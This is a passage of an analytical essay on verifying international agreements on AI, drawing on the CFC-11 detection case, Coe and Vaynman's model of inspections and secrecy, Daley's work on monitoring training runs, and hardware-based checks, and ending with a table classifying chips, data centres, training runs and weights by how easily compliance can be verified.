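In 2019, Rigby and colleagues traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. They used frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, and computer models of the winds that had carried the air there. Annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

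Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies told its investigators that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China's government inspected factories, closed illegal producers and promised better monitoring. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions had returned to their earlier level by 2019.

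The air measurements worked without China's permission because CFC-11 lasts for decades and spreads around the world. Lawful production had also almost stopped, so new gas was a sign of a violation. Computing leaves no similar trace in the air. The scientists published their finding more than five years after emissions began to rise. That delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, but a developer could complete dozens of secret training runs in that time.

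### What inspectors learn by accident

Without such a signal that can be detected from a distance, governments usually need access to each other's facilities. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this need for access is the main obstacle to arms control, because the visits that prove compliance can also expose military secrets.

Their model involves a state that may secretly build weapons and a rival that wants to stop it. The state's secret work has a probability λ of succeeding in a given period, which would bring it an advantage G. The work costs k, and if it does not succeed, the rival notices it with probability τ. Rewards for keeping the agreement are worth up to S, and the state loses them if the rival catches it or the new weapons appear. Leaving out a small adjustment for time, the state keeps its promise if:

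[λ + (1 − λ)τ] × S ≥ λG − k

Suppose that G is 100, S is 20 and k is 2. If secret work has a 10% chance of success, the rival needs a 33% chance of noticing it. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the rival needs an 88% chance. The faster a country could cheat successfully, the closer the inspections have to be, so better training methods would mean that an AI agreement needed closer inspections.

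The state being inspected also has to limit access, because a rival that learns too much may do better to attack or build up its forces than to keep the agreement. An agreement is possible only if one side needs no more access than the other can safely give. The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, even when the temptation to cheat was very strong.

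Iraq shows how this can trap a country with little to hide. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. His refusal made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the invasion of 2003. Proposals that treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of cheating, such as Shavit's scheme for monitoring chips, could lead to the same mistake.

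Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict in the years between the world wars, when Britain resisted inspections that France considered essential. The great powers managed to limit only large warships, which their spies could count without inspections. Along with Iraq and the Cold War, these arms races account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. The three groups of cases cover very different periods and weapons, but they cannot prove that secrecy was the main obstacle everywhere.

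The conflict also depends on what a rule forbids. A ban on producing nuclear material requires visits to a few large plants, while a ban on turning that material into bombs could require searches of many military bases. A total ban may be simpler to apply than a generous cap, but it needs closer monitoring, because one hidden weapon matters more if nobody else has any.

### Can better monitoring prevent an agreement?

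Daley applies this reasoning to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare its largest training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. He places AI clusters between missiles and biotechnology because the clusters are large and visible but handle both permitted and forbidden work.

To check a declaration, monitors might ask for lists of chips, records of their use and measurements of network traffic. From these, they could learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading developer trains its models. Over time, even the dates of training runs might show how often a company experiments, and even records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's data centres are.

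Daley argues that better monitoring can leave fewer terms that both sides would accept. AI tools that detect forbidden training can also extract secrets from the same data, and future tools might extract more from records that a rival has kept. A government may therefore share less data. That leaves more doubt about compliance, which gives domestic opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more intrusive checks. Those checks make the other side more afraid of spying.

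Better monitoring could make an agreement impossible, as an invented scale of access from 0 to 100 illustrates. Suppose that monitors need a level of 40 and the other side will accept up to 50, so an agreement is possible. Better analysis then reduces the level monitors need to 30, but it also makes their data so revealing that the other side will now accept only 25, which is too low for an agreement.

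The effect depends on where the information comes from. Coe and Vaynman credit better unilateral monitoring with making the missile agreement of 1972 possible. Satellites could count missile silos without the other side's help. Daley's warning applies most strongly to records that a country has to hand over, and inspectors would need such records to find out what a cluster is computing. He does not measure how much could be learned from AI records, so the size of the effect is unknown.

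Technical progress also cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither figure followed from seismology; both were political judgements. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that the agreement cannot be verified.

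### Checks that reveal little

Many engineers hope to avoid the problem by designing checks that reveal the answer to one question and nothing else. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that states add verification hardware to a large share of their data-centre chips. In one version, the hardware would show whether each country was following agreed rules but would not block forbidden work. Other countries would have to respond to violations themselves, most likely by ending their own compliance.

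Baker and colleagues likewise want the detailed data to stay confidential. Small computers that both sides had examined could analyse it and release only a conclusion, such as whether a training run stayed below the limit. Baker and colleagues also warn that a monitoring system could concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of it for enforcement.

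The choice of rule affects how much a check has to reveal. Scher and Thiergart think an ideal agreement might require international approval of a developer's evidence that its model is safe, but they use limits on training compute as a substitute because the science of AI safety is still undeveloped. A compute limit also protects secrets better, because the result of a check can be a single number, or just "yes" or "no", whereas reviewers of safety evidence would need to know far more about the model.

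Even one-word answers can leak information if inspectors ask often enough. Daily reports on whether a cluster was training a large model would reveal the developer's whole schedule within a year. Daley therefore asks for "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. He would test how much a rival could learn by asking repeatedly or by combining the answers with other sources. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach works against a determined state. The proposals are therefore promising but do not yet solve Coe and Vaynman's problem.

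### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail. An AI system's purpose is hidden in its software, and armies and companies will use AI in so many ways that inspections would expose too much. They suggest that governments limit how AI is used instead of who may have it, although governments could then respond only after harm had occurred.

Vaynman and Volpe's forecast treats AI as one technology. A government could also regulate chips, data centres, training runs and weights separately, and these differ a great deal. Vaynman and Volpe did not classify them separately, so the table is an interpretation of their scheme, and some entries are debatable.

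| Object and rule | Telling forbidden from permitted | Other secrets at risk | Closest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on AI chip production | Fairly easy, by counting | Many, about manufacturing | Easy to distinguish, many uses |
| Limits on how sold chips are used | Hard | Many | Dead zone |
| Registration of large data centres | Fairly easy | Few, if inspectors only confirm the site | Easy to distinguish, few uses |
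| Limits on large training runs | Hard | Many at shared sites, fewer at dedicated ones | Dead zone, or hard to distinguish with few uses |
| Limits on copies of model weights | Hard | Many, on any computer that could hold a copy | Dead zone |

The same object can fall into different groups because what inspectors have to see depends on the rule. They can confirm that a large data centre exists without learning what it computes, but they need much more access to check compliance with a limit on its use. A cap on chip production resembles the old limits on warships because inspectors could count finished chips as they leave the factory, without access to the machines that make them. Model weights are closer to pathogens because both can be reproduced from a single small sample, so inspectors gain little from measuring the amount.

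Large training runs are the hardest activity to classify in this comparison, and governments could influence how they are classified. Many data centres now mix training with commercial services, and some may also do military work, so an inspector could see many unrelated secrets. If governments required the largest runs to take place at separate sites, inspectors there would see much less that was irrelevant to the agreement. Training would then be more like uranium enrichment, which states have allowed foreign inspectors to watch. Companies would lose money whenever chips at these sites stood idle between runs, and developers' methods would still need protection. The arrangement would also work only as long as dangerous models needed large clusters.
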